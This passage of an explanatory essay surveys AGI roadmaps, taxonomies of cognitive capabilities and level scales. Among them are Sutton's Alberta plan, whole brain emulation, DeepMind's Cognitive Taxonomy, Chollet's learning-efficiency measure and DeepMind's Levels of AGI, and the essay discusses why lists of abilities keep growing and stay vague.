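| 2. Representation II | Build new features from old ones and discard weak ones | New features prove useful without hurting performance in the meantime |
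| 3. Prediction I | Repeat steps 1 and 2 for signals that unfold in real time | Ideally, the program learns about one way of behaving while following another |
| 4. Control I | Repeat steps 1 to 3 for choosing actions | A part that acts and a part that predicts reward learn together, continually and robustly |
| 5. Prediction II | Extend prediction to average reward over unending experience | Earlier methods carry over with few changes |
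| 6. Control II | Assemble test problems that never end or restart | The set is good enough to test learning and planning |
| 7. Planning I | Plan for high average reward | Planning works with a table of situations, then with approximations |
| 8. Prototype-AI I | Combine learning, planning and a model that looks one step ahead | One agent has everything except skills that extend over time |
| 9. Planning II | Choose which possible situations to consider first | None stated; the aim is more efficient planning |
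| 10. Prototype-AI II | Turn useful features into subtasks, learn a skill for each, and predict its results | The agent plans with skills it has found for itself |
| 11. Prototype-AI III, "Oak" | Keep judging features, subtasks and skills, and replace useless ones | The agent's concepts and skills keep improving |
| 12. Prototype-IA (intelligence amplification) | Use an agent to assist a person or another agent | The partner decides faster and better "in non-trivial ways" |

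Step 12 comes closest to a test that an outsider could run. Several of the other steps are finished when the researchers are satisfied. The researchers wrote that step 8 might turn out "easy and non-impressive", in which case they would complete it and move on.

Sutton and colleagues explained that they could not put the steps in a firmer order because building a complete system requires algorithms for the core abilities, but nobody can know which abilities are core until a complete system exists. They chose to work on the parts and the whole at once and accept some wasted effort. They warned that the word "roadmap" wrongly suggests a straight line, and invited people to start at any step. By 2022 researchers had already published a version of step 11's device for combining skills and a preliminary example of step 12, while questions in step 1 remained open.

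The plan has also continued since DeepMind closed the Alberta office where it was first based. In 2023 Sutton was planning a non-profit, OpenMind Research, to carry out the work, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). He and Khurram Javed have since founded Oak Lab, which shares its name with step 11 of the plan. They discuss the lab in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

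Other builders have rejected a sequence altogether. Goertzel and Yu wanted to develop six applications at once, ranging from genomics and theorem proving to mobile robots. They thought that working on diverse areas together was critical to keeping the system general, and projected in 2014 that the work could take "a decade or less".

### Copying a brain

A whole brain emulation would be a software copy of a particular brain, made by scanning the brain in detail and turning the scan into a model. When run on a computer, the model should behave essentially like the original brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap to this goal in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a 2007 workshop at Oxford. They thought the goal was well defined, but saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success" for AI.

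*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* distinguishes eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain. Level 1 models what each part of the mind computes, and level 2 models the connections between brain regions. Level 3 averages the activity of groups of neurons, while level 4 represents the firing of neurons and the changing state of their connections. Level 5 adds currents and voltages, level 6 the concentrations of substances such as neurotransmitters, and level 7 proteins. Levels 8 and 9 add the states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell. Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions. The finer levels need far more computing power but less understanding of what the brain is doing. In an informal poll, most participants expected to need a level between 4 and 6. They agreed that this would require scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

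In the first phase, researchers develop the methods and join them into an automated pipeline from tissue sample to simulation. In the second, they apply it to progressively larger and more complex nervous systems: those of a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans*, an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human.

These stages are more clearly defined than "can read" or "can plan" because researchers can compare the copy with an original. They could train a snail, scan its brain and check whether the emulation still gives the trained response. They could also check whether an inventory of a piece of brain includes every connection at a given resolution. A roadmap defined by behaviour has no such original, so somebody has to choose which tasks represent reading and how well the machine must do them.

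Sandberg and Bostrom were unsure whether a brain could be emulated at any level of detail short of individual atoms. This would require what they called scale separation, meaning that the larger-scale behaviour of a system does not depend on the details below. A computer has scale separation, since an emulator can reproduce the logic of an old machine and ignore its electric currents, but turbulent water does not. If the brain resembles turbulence in this respect, emulation may be impossible.

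Another doubt was whether a scan could reveal what each part does. Electron microscopes could show how neurons connect but much less about their chemical state. Biologists had published the wiring of all 302 neurons in *C. elegans* in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behaviour. Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, told MIRI in an interview that those involved largely agreed the report was not a real roadmap, because it concentrated on collecting structural data and did not explicitly address working out how an unknown system functions.

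The order is also looser than the series of animals suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom found few technologies that could not be started until another was finished, and thought researchers might skip the worm and start with a more complex invertebrate. Behaviour is a criterion again at the end, because a human emulation must show the full range of human behaviour and learning. Sandberg and Bostrom left aside their most ambitious criteria, which concern social roles, consciousness and personal identity.

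### A network of paths

Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted a map that could show many routes, so they adapted scenario network mapping, a planning method from 2005. The result is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. One layer of points contains technologies and the other contains milestones. For example, a new form of machine memory would belong in the technology layer, and answering questions about a novel would belong in the milestone layer. Two rival technologies could both lead to that milestone, so reaching it would not prove that both existed.

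The full procedure takes 15 to 20 experts about 16 hours, over as little as two days. They use sticky notes, coloured ribbon and a large wall.

In the first workshop, which lasts about three hours, participants map the present. They name the technologies that drive AI research, list recent milestones for each, and vote on them with stickers. They then build an "event tree" around each of the most important milestones, with causes on the left and results on the right, and the facilitator connects the trees with ribbon.

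In the second workshop, which lasts about five hours, the participants describe different visions of how AGI might arrive and split into two groups. The forward group works out what today's technologies are likely to lead to, while the backward group starts from each vision and works out what would have to come before it. Suppose the forward group expects language models to acquire lasting memory, and the backward group decides that a household robot would need it. The facilitator merges the two notes, creating a path from the present to that vision.

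In the third workshop, also about five hours long, participants connect the rest. Each group revises its work, everyone votes on what to keep, and small teams fill gaps between paths or break an item into its parts. In the last three hours, the participants vote on the new links, settle the technology layer and add the milestones, removing any that too few people find relevant or plausible.

Letting each design have its own path resolves the 2009 disagreement over whose design the roadmap should suit. But the arrows between milestones still depend on the participants' judgement, and an arrow that many of them support may be wrong.

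The full workshop seems never to have taken place. Gruetzemacher and Paradice held one development session with early-career AGI researchers, which helped them design the procedure and which a large majority of participants found very valuable. They then appealed for leading experts to take part in a full version. The project left behind a procedure and a generic diagram, but no map from a full workshop appears to have been published. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, proposed a further method that would add probable dates to such a map, and Gruetzemacher (2020), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, reported demonstrating two new mapping techniques. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) still described little public work on mapping the technological landscape.

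The *AI Roadmap Institute* of GoodAI, a Czech company, tried to collect different groups' roadmaps and compare them in a common language. It sorted them into those about building general AI and those about keeping humanity safe and life after general AI. It also drew a flow chart of how a race to develop AGI might unfold. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought it was perhaps the closest existing thing to the map they wanted, though less technical.

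### When abilities arrive out of order

The 2009 landscape allows a rough test of whether machines follow the human order, because it predates most of the advances in deep learning. It placed preschool learning at the lower-middle levels of development and reading comprehension at the middle to high levels. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was an early exception to the human order, but a defender of that order could set it aside because Deep Blue was a specialised program.

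Language models are harder to set aside. In February 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, which could write impressive text on common topics and do elementary reading comprehension without training for those particular tasks. It had never played with blocks or taken part in the role play of the preschool scenario. Mikolov's curriculum put reading near the end, after a long education in a simple world, whereas OpenAI started with a large quantity of text that people had written for one another. Mikolov and his co-authors could fairly reply that GPT-2 had not learned to learn in the way they wanted, but that would mean a machine can reach the reading milestone without the skills that were supposed to come before it.

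Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that progress in games had called 43.75 per cent of the 2009 map into question, and that language models raised the total to over half. They cited DeepMind's work on Atari games in 2015, Go in 2017 and *StarCraft II* in 2019, but no comparable advance in preschool learning. The percentages mean little because they depend on how much of the chart each scenario covers, and the two researchers warned against reading them as realistic measures of progress. DeepMind had also trained its *StarCraft* system for that one game, whereas the roadmap required a system that could learn unfamiliar games. Even so, AI systems partly succeeded at reading before they had comparable success at preschool learning, which contradicts the order of the milestones.

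In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) made a serious case for some kind of order. They argued that "capabilities are achieved sequentially" and that some unlock many others. They proposed asking experts to draw arrows between milestones and watching those with the most outgoing arrows as early warnings. Their best example from AI is the training of many-layered neural networks, which arguably prepared the way for fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. This is good evidence that a technique can come before its uses, but it does not show that translation and speech recognition must come in a particular order. Most AGI roadmaps order abilities like these.

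The forecast "milestone 3 reached, so milestone 4 is next" holds only if milestone 3 was the last thing missing for milestone 4 and no later milestone can arrive first. A numbered list doesn't establish either condition. If five milestones remain and the forecaster knows nothing about their order, milestone 4 has a one-in-five chance of coming next. Even when one milestone does depend on another, reaching the first doesn't tell us when the second will arrive, as the decades since the mapping of the worm's neurons show.

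It is more useful to ask how the system reached milestone 3 and what else the same method might do. GPT-2's reading ability gave good reason to expect more progress on school assessments, but hardly any reason to expect a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

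## Why lists of capabilities grow and stay vague

A map needs a list of abilities, even if it doesn't put them in order, and these lists have been getting longer. The one from the 2009 workshop has 87 entries, counting both areas and subareas. The Cognitive Taxonomy that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 has 145, and its developers, Burnell and colleagues, call it a starting point. A longer list mostly doesn't make it easier to decide whether a system has human-level abilities. The DeepMind taxonomy is a good example of why, because it is careful work and its developers are open about its difficulties.

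### One map from top to bottom

Eight of the taxonomy's ten faculties, such as perception and memory, are basic. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties at once. Below the faculties the tree goes down three more steps. One branch runs like this:

1. Perception has five entries below it: vision, hearing, text, other senses, and combining the senses.
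2. Visual perception divides into low-level perception (edges, colours, movement) and high-level perception, which interprets what is there.
3. High-level visual perception has seven entries: recognising objects, locating them, counting them, understanding still images, understanding video, picking out letters and words, and reading comprehension.
4. Reading comprehension is "the ability to understand the meaning of language presented in a visual form".

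The branch ends there. A footnote adds that a system must have mastered at least one language. Learning more languages belongs under learning, and the number of languages a system already knows belongs under memory.

The whole tree has 10 entries at the top, then 45, 38 and 52 at the depths below.

| Faculty | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Total below the faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | 6 | 28 | 39 |
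| Generation | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Attention | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Learning | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Memory | 5 | 5 | 13 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Metacognition | 3 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Executive functions | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Problem solving | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Social cognition | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Perception has almost eight times as many entries as reasoning, but the entries differ greatly in breadth, as they did in the workshop's list. Deductive reasoning is one entry, and so is detecting the pitch of a sound. The counts probably reflect how finely psychologists have divided up the senses and where Burnell and colleagues stopped subdividing.

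### How the list gets longer

Scenario network mapping, the workshop method that Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted for AGI, includes a rule called the holonic principle, which holds that every item on the map is part of something larger and made of smaller parts. Participants can therefore break down any item that is too coarse to work with. Gruetzemacher and Paradice saw this as an advantage for poorly understood technologies, which may be easier to anticipate through their components. But the principle gives participants no reason to stop at any particular depth.

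Reading comprehension shows how easily a capability can be split further. For their reading scenario, Adams and colleagues borrowed four roles of a reader from teaching material: code breaker, meaning maker, text user and text critic. The meaning maker needs literal comprehension, inferential comprehension and critical thinking. The text critic considers the author's purpose, checks whether the text is fair and looks for misinformation. These roles and their skills add two levels below the end of DeepMind's branch. Looking for misinformation could be split again, because checking a medical leaflet takes different knowledge from checking a history book.

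Another example is "STEM knowledge", a single entry at depth 4. In *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025) designed a framework for just one part of it, the engineering of physical systems, and left out software to keep the job manageable. The framework has six levels, from remembering facts to reflecting on designs. It also separates problems by whether the engineer evaluates a given design or works back from requirements to a new one, whether the design's behaviour changes over time, and whether the options are fixed in advance. Testers are then supposed to adapt the framework to particular products, such as aircraft propulsion or heating and ventilation.

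The DeepMind tree has 145 entries, and 110 of them have nothing below them. Splitting each of those 110 into four would increase the total to 585.

Lists of capabilities also grow because people can do an unlimited variety of things. Burnell and colleagues write that listing every type of problem humans can solve would be impossible, so they describe a few important ones. Morris and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the tasks a general intelligence could perform, so they asked for a living benchmark, a test set with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks indefinitely. Testers could show that a system falls short of a given level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. To be credited with that level, the system would have to pass most of the benchmark, including tasks the testers had just added. Morris and colleagues argue that at some point, any undiscovered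 failures will be too unusual to matter in practice.

Morris and colleagues' approach is a sensible way to deal with an endless list, but they did not say which tasks should be in the benchmark, whether any should be compulsory, or what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people also perform unevenly. Suppose the testers set it at 90 per cent and a system passes 95 of 100 tasks. If they then add 20 tasks and the system fails them all, its score falls to 79 per cent and it loses its rating, although it can do everything it could do before. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the new tasks exposed a real weakness or the testers went looking for oddities.

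Abilities also combine. A robot might see well and plan well but fail to change its plan when it sees a closed door, and separate tests of vision and planning would miss that. Eight basic faculties make 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more (2⁸ = 256 possibilities, minus the eight with only one faculty and the one with none). The taxonomy names two of these composites. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to measure how well a system combines senses, for each combination of senses. Vision, hearing and text make four combinations. Adding touch, smell and temperature, which they mention as possible additions, would make 57.

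Nobody proposes testing all 247 combinations, and many would surely be redundant if results on individual faculties predicted results on combinations of them. But researchers need data, not just a list of faculties, to find out whether that holds for a particular kind of machine.

Some entries are added because a machine passed a test and people were not convinced that it was intelligent. The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, each time a computer learned to do something such as play good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thought the critics had a point, though people often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, which is evidence of a general ability to learn. The same skill in a program is much weaker evidence, because the skill may come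 from the programmers' intelligence. Chess was therefore a poor test for machines from the start, but this became obvious only when a machine passed it. A critic who then proposes another task of the same sort will probably have to replace it too when a machine succeeds at it.

Language tests grew partly this way. GLUE, a set of English tasks whose public ranking opened in 2018, dealt only with single sentences and pairs of sentences. Its successor, SuperGLUE, added question answering and working out what pronouns such as "she" refer to. In January 2021 Microsoft said one of its models had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites the announcement as an example of reading far too much into a benchmark.

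Finally, machines can do things that people can't. A person has to see or touch written text, while a language model receives it directly as numerical codes. Burnell and colleagues gave this "text perception" its own branch, with six entries, although they grant that it is not strictly a fundamental human capability. They also say that later versions of the taxonomy may need to include image generation and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Morris and colleagues imagined stranger abilities, such as communicating with animals. Such abilities fit awkwardly on a map of human-level ability because there is no human performance to compare them with. For text, Burnell and colleagues set a reasonable standard, that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for LiDAR.

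### Why detail does not settle disputes

This matters because the narrow entries use words as open to interpretation as the broad ones, so a new entry may not make any disagreement easier to resolve.

Suppose a system reads a letter of complaint and correctly answers who is complaining, about what and since when, but takes the sarcastic thanks in the last line as sincere. Because the definition of reading comprehension depends on understanding meaning, two reasonable people could disagree about whether the system has it. Separating literal from inferential comprehension helps a little, because they can then agree that the system passed on literal comprehension and made an inferential mistake. But they still have to decide which inferences a competent reader must get right, and they may disagree about whether missing sarcasm is a failure of reading or of theory of mind, which belongs to a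 different faculty.

Some entries are hard to tell apart. Under hearing, the taxonomy lists both "speech comprehension" (understanding spoken language) and "listening comprehension" (understanding language in auditory form). Other entries could fit in several categories. Burnell and colleagues put working memory under executive functions but say it also involves memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They put attentional control under attention but note that psychologists often count it as an executive function. A system's knowledge of its own limitations is under metacognition, though they say it could be treated as a special case of world knowledge, which is under memory. Intuitive physics appears under both memory and problem solving, much as sympathy appeared twice in the 2012 list.

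These overlaps aren't exactly mistakes, since the abilities themselves may overlap, but they affect the results. If a system fails a test of working memory, its profile shows weak executive functions, but it would show weak memory if working memory were listed under memory.

The boundaries between capabilities are also unclear. Burnell and colleagues distinguish low-level from high-level perception by how much each involves interpreting meaning, and cite evidence that brain damage can affect one without the other. But they call the dividing line "somewhat fuzzy", because perceptual abilities lie on a spectrum from detecting contrast to understanding a scene. Adding a middle category would create a second unclear boundary.

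A precise test of a capability may cover only part of it. Visual counting, the ability to determine how many objects or entities are in a scene, looks like one of the easiest entries to make precise. A tester could photograph between one and twenty coins on a plain table and mark each answer right or wrong. Everyone would agree on the scores, but a system could count the coins correctly in every photograph and still be unable to count people in a crowd.

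So the tester widens the task. With overlapping coins, the right count is still fairly clear. With chairs in a café, someone has to decide whether a stool counts. With "objects in this kitchen", someone has to decide whether a block with five knives in it is one object or six, and whether the drawers count. Each step covers more of what people mean by counting but adds more cases on which careful people would disagree. A narrow test can settle every case it covers, while a description that covers nearly everything settles very little. Adding detail to a map of capabilities shifts the balance between coverage and clarity but doesn't remove the trade-off.

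### Collections that stand in for everything

Benchmark designers usually try to escape the trade-off by collecting many precise tasks. If a task about coins is too narrow, they can add tasks about chairs, crowds and several hundred other things. Raji and colleagues compare the result to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall and reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

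Researchers have treated two collections, ImageNet and GLUE, as measures of general ability. ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier sets. Its designers took the categories almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database that other researchers had built for a different purpose, so they range from breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". About 45 per cent of the images came from the United States, and around 1 per cent each from China and India. The designers of GLUE, a set of language tasks, asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and reduced them to eight or nine, largely on practical grounds such as licences, awkward formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The final set did not systematically cover negation or how context changes what a speaker means.

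A test doesn't need to contain everything if its makers know enough about what it is meant to represent. Pollsters can learn about millions of people by questioning a thousand because they have a fairly good idea of who the voters are, and can draw a sample from them or correct it afterwards. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, so nobody can say how well eight of them represent the rest. A larger collection made in the same way has the same problem, which is why Raji and colleagues write that the solution "is not to add more rooms".

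They recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated context. For broader questions, they recommend test suites that vary one feature at a time, analysis of the errors a system makes, and experiments that remove a component to see what it contributed. They explicitly set AGI aside and address only claims about general vision or general language ability. But their argument seems to apply more strongly to AGI, since vision and language are only two parts of an AGI map.

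Things have not improved much since. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly less than half had no argument or evidence for their construct validity.

### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists can check their lists of abilities against the test scores of large numbers of people. Even so, the lists have grown.

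The most extreme case is the American psychologist J. P. Guilford's model, which arranged abilities in a three-dimensional grid. Each ability was an operation, such as memory or evaluation, on one kind of content, such as symbols or meanings, that led to one kind of product, such as a class or a relation. Five operations, four contents and six products made 120 abilities. Guilford later added 60 more by splitting two categories. Dividing one of the contents into visual and auditory raised the total to 150, and dividing memory into recording and retention raised it to 180.

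Guilford's data gave the grid much less support than people had thought, because he analyzed them with Procrustean rotation, a statistical method that turns the patterns in the data to match the theory as closely as possible. Sternberg (2022), in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, recounts that critics found random data could fit Guilford's theory well, and random theories could fit his data equally well. This didn't prove the theory wrong, though Sternberg writes that 180 independent abilities never seemed plausible.

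Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most of the major individual intelligence tests, has a much firmer basis. Raymond Cattell began with two broad abilities, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned). John Horn expanded the list, and in 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets that arranged abilities in three layers with g at the top. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes how the two broad abilities became eight to ten, and reports that leading experts now think the research supports perhaps as many as 20. Totals differ elsewhere, partly because some accounts count only the abilities that tests usually cover. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* lists 17 broad abilities and uses nine. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations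 for Mathematics* lists about eight, with more than 80 narrow abilities below them.

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, reports proposals for more changes, which would add emotional intelligence, divide perceptual speed in two, and separate finding one's way through large spaces from handling small shapes. McGrew also explains that the theory's name suggests more agreement than there was. In 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a shared label, mainly so that people working on two commercial tests could communicate more easily. McGrew calls the union an arranged marriage and would now prefer to speak of "CHC theories". The best-established map of human abilities still has an unresolved dispute about its top entry, g, which Horn thought was a statistical abstraction and Carroll thought might reflect something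 biological.

Critics also considered the evidence circular, because test authors used the theory to design their tests and then used the results to support the theory. McGrew, one of those test authors, accepts that this criticism was fair in the early years but considers it moot now. A later analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, supported the theory's classification of all but one of 66 tests. This strongly supports using the categories to sort tests, but it doesn't show that they are the smallest or most natural parts of intelligence.

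Horn compared Carroll's synthesis to Mendeleev's periodic table. The periodic table has also grown, but every element has an atomic number, so nobody can fit a new one between carbon and nitrogen. Abilities have no equivalent of the atomic number. Sternberg argues that psychologists searching for the basic processes of intelligence would not recognise them if they found them, because no experiment can show that a process is basic. He includes his own early work in this criticism.

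Research on attention shows that data can correct a classification in ways that refining a definition cannot. For *How do we measure attention?* (2021), Treviño, Zhu and colleagues gave 14 tests to 636 people online. They looked for clusters in the results of 357 participants and checked them on the other 279. The five clusters they found were attentional capacity, search, sustained attention, repeating strings of digits, and arithmetic. Clinicians often use digit-repeating and arithmetic tests to measure attention, and the researchers concluded that clinicians should stop classifying them as attention tests.

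But the number of clusters depends heavily on which tests are included. Treviño and colleagues describe an earlier study that found one general attention factor and another that found four types of attention. The two studies shared only one task. It can also be unclear from a test's name what the test measures. In the Digit Symbol Coding test, people use a key to match digits with symbols as fast as they can. Different researchers have claimed that it measures attention, psychomotor speed, working memory, processing speed or executive function. On DeepMind's map, a poor result could count against attention, executive functions or neither, since Burnell and colleagues treat processing speed as separate from the ten faculties.

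### Measuring learning instead

Chollet thought that psychology's exact list of abilities should be, at best, a source of inspiration for testing machines. People do not normally practise for an intelligence test, so it shows how they cope with tasks they haven't prepared for, and Chollet wanted tests for machines to keep that feature. The developers of an AI system usually know the tasks in a benchmark, so they can train the system for them or build in the right knowledge until it reaches whatever level of skill they want. With a wider benchmark, they have to do this for more skills, but Chollet argued that it is still the same kind of test.

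He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the task differs a lot from anything the system has met before. Prior knowledge is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, including what its developers put there. Chollet averages the result over a range of tasks.

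Suppose two systems learn the same new card game to the same standard. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, and the game is equally unfamiliar to both. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Adding knowledge and experience gives divisors of 20 and 1,000, so the first system scores 50 times as high, although an ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores. In practice nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet also published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract visual puzzles that rely on a small, stated stock of basic knowledge.

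Averaging a system's learning ability over a range of tasks addresses several causes of growth. Reading comprehension would not need an entry, because Chollet regards reading and writing as acquired skills that a system with good learning abilities should be able to pick up. The list would also not need a new entry whenever a machine mastered a new game. But somebody still has to choose the tasks. Chollet chooses those that fit within human experience, which is as open-ended as the list Morris and colleagues said nobody could complete. Missing tasks matter less here, though, because the tasks serve as samples of one ability.

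Others doubt that the definition captures what people mean by intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a benchmark made of one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. That would repeat the coin-counting problem by substituting a precise test for a broad ability.

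Skill and learning efficiency need separate tests, and which test is useful depends on what someone wants to know. An employer who needs contracts checked doesn't care whether the system learned from a hundred examples or a hundred million. Chollet agrees that measuring skill is entirely appropriate when the task is the goal. A measure of learning efficiency would be more useful to someone who wants to know how the system will cope with work nobody has thought of yet.

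### What an unfinished list is good for

Lists of abilities have worked well when people had a specific decision to make. In 1943, long before he listed 180 abilities, Guilford led an Army Air Forces project that identified nine abilities important for flying a plane. Tests based on them helped raise the proportion of trainees who graduated. The psychologists didn't need to show that the nine abilities were basic or complete, because they could check whether the tests picked better trainees. A map of general intelligence has no comparable result to check against, but it can still help people decide what to test next.

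When Burnell and colleagues compared their list of capabilities with existing benchmarks, they found useful tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Researchers can act on these findings without deciding whether attentional control is an executive function.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions using the list of model capabilities associated with the EU's AI Act. A model's tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6 per cent of the coverage relevant to regulation, and reliable performance for 31.2 per cent. No question in these public benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

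The two percentages depend on how the analysts assigned questions to categories, so different category boundaries would give different figures. The zeros are much less sensitive to those boundaries. If none of nearly 200,000 questions fits an entry even loosely, people can see that tests are missing without a precise definition of the entry. The method can only find gaps in abilities that somebody has listed, which is a fair reason to keep adding entries even if the list will never be complete.

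## How progress is cut into levels

A scale of levels describes how far AI has come more briefly than a list of 145 abilities, because it replaces many results with a single label. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is probably the best-known scale for AGI. Morris and colleagues published it in 2023, presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They wanted to give researchers, companies and governments a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

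Other researchers separate levels by the kind of work a system does, by how thoroughly people have tested it, or by whether it can improve itself. So two scales can rank the same system differently even if everyone agrees on what it can do.

### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from their comparison of nine definitions of AGI:

1. Capabilities, not processes: a system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
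2. Generality and performance: it must do many things and do them well.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones: it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it doesn't need a body.
4. Potential, not deployment: a system that could do a job counts, even if the law or safety concerns keep it out of use.
5. Ecological validity: tests should use realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically.
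6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The scale is a grid of performance by generality. A narrow system has a clearly limited task or set of tasks. A general one can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from Morris and colleagues, who described the placements as approximate.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples | General examples |
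|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
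| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

Level 4 had the name "Virtuoso" before the revision. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

A general system's overall level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 revision still placed AI at "emerging" rather than "competent" AGI.

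The grid makes some arguments about the word "AGI" easier to settle, because people who disagree about which level deserves the name can still agree on a system's level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought that chatbots were already AGIs in 2023, used a definition that fits level 1. Legg's definition fits level 2, and Morris and colleagues thought OpenAI's was closest to level 4.

Ratings can be compared only if they use the same reference population, which is easy to lose track of. "Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert (level 3) because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But that level requires a system to match the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, and drawing better than most people is much easier than drawing better than most illustrators.

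The same example shows a tension between two of the principles. Morris and colleagues thought DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work. Judged by its potential, the model stays at level 3. But they also wanted ecologically valid tests to approximate performance in real use, and that standard would put it at level 2.

### Which tasks, and how many of them

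The grid does not specify which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, or whether any are compulsory. Morris and colleagues thought people from many organisations and disciplines should help decide. Until someone settles these questions, the levels are much less precise than the percentiles.

Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 90 of 100 text tasks and 10 of 50 physical tasks. It passes 90 per cent of the text tasks but 67 per cent of all 150. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, the system is a Competent AGI on the text tasks alone but not on both lists together. Morris and colleagues would use only the text tasks, since their definition of AGI doesn't require physical ability. Someone who prefers Nilsson's employment test, which includes jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, would use both.

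The pass mark matters too. If a simple majority were enough, the same system would be Competent on either list.

Suppose the ten text tasks the system fails include every task that involves learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills a key prerequisite for generality, but leave open whether a system must pass those tasks. If it must, even passing 99 of 100 tasks might not be enough.

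It is also unclear whether the people in the comparison should be allowed to use tools, including AI. Morris and colleagues give the example of testing whether a self-driving car is safe enough. Comparing it with someone driving an old car would not be very informative, because people increasingly drive with automatic safety aids. But if the people can use AI, their performance improves as AI does, and a system may have to improve just to stay at the same percentile.

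Others object that the scale has five levels of performance above zero but only two degrees of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised this division and proposed five levels of generality, based on how broad a range of tasks an agent has mastered. These levels would distinguish a system that can do a few related jobs from one that can do most office work, but someone would still have to decide which tasks count towards breadth.

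*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include the lead author of the original levels, describes a level as a floor of capability with spikes rising above it. This is a helpful way to picture a system that is adequate at most things and brilliant at a few. The paper also allows for valleys of weaker performance, so a level isn't strictly a floor. For example, a system that passes 90 of 100 tasks may fail the other ten completely.

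### Autonomy has its own levels

Morris and colleagues added a separate scale for autonomy because a system's capabilities don't determine how much people let it do alone. The last column of the table below shows the capabilities they thought would probably make each level of autonomy practical.

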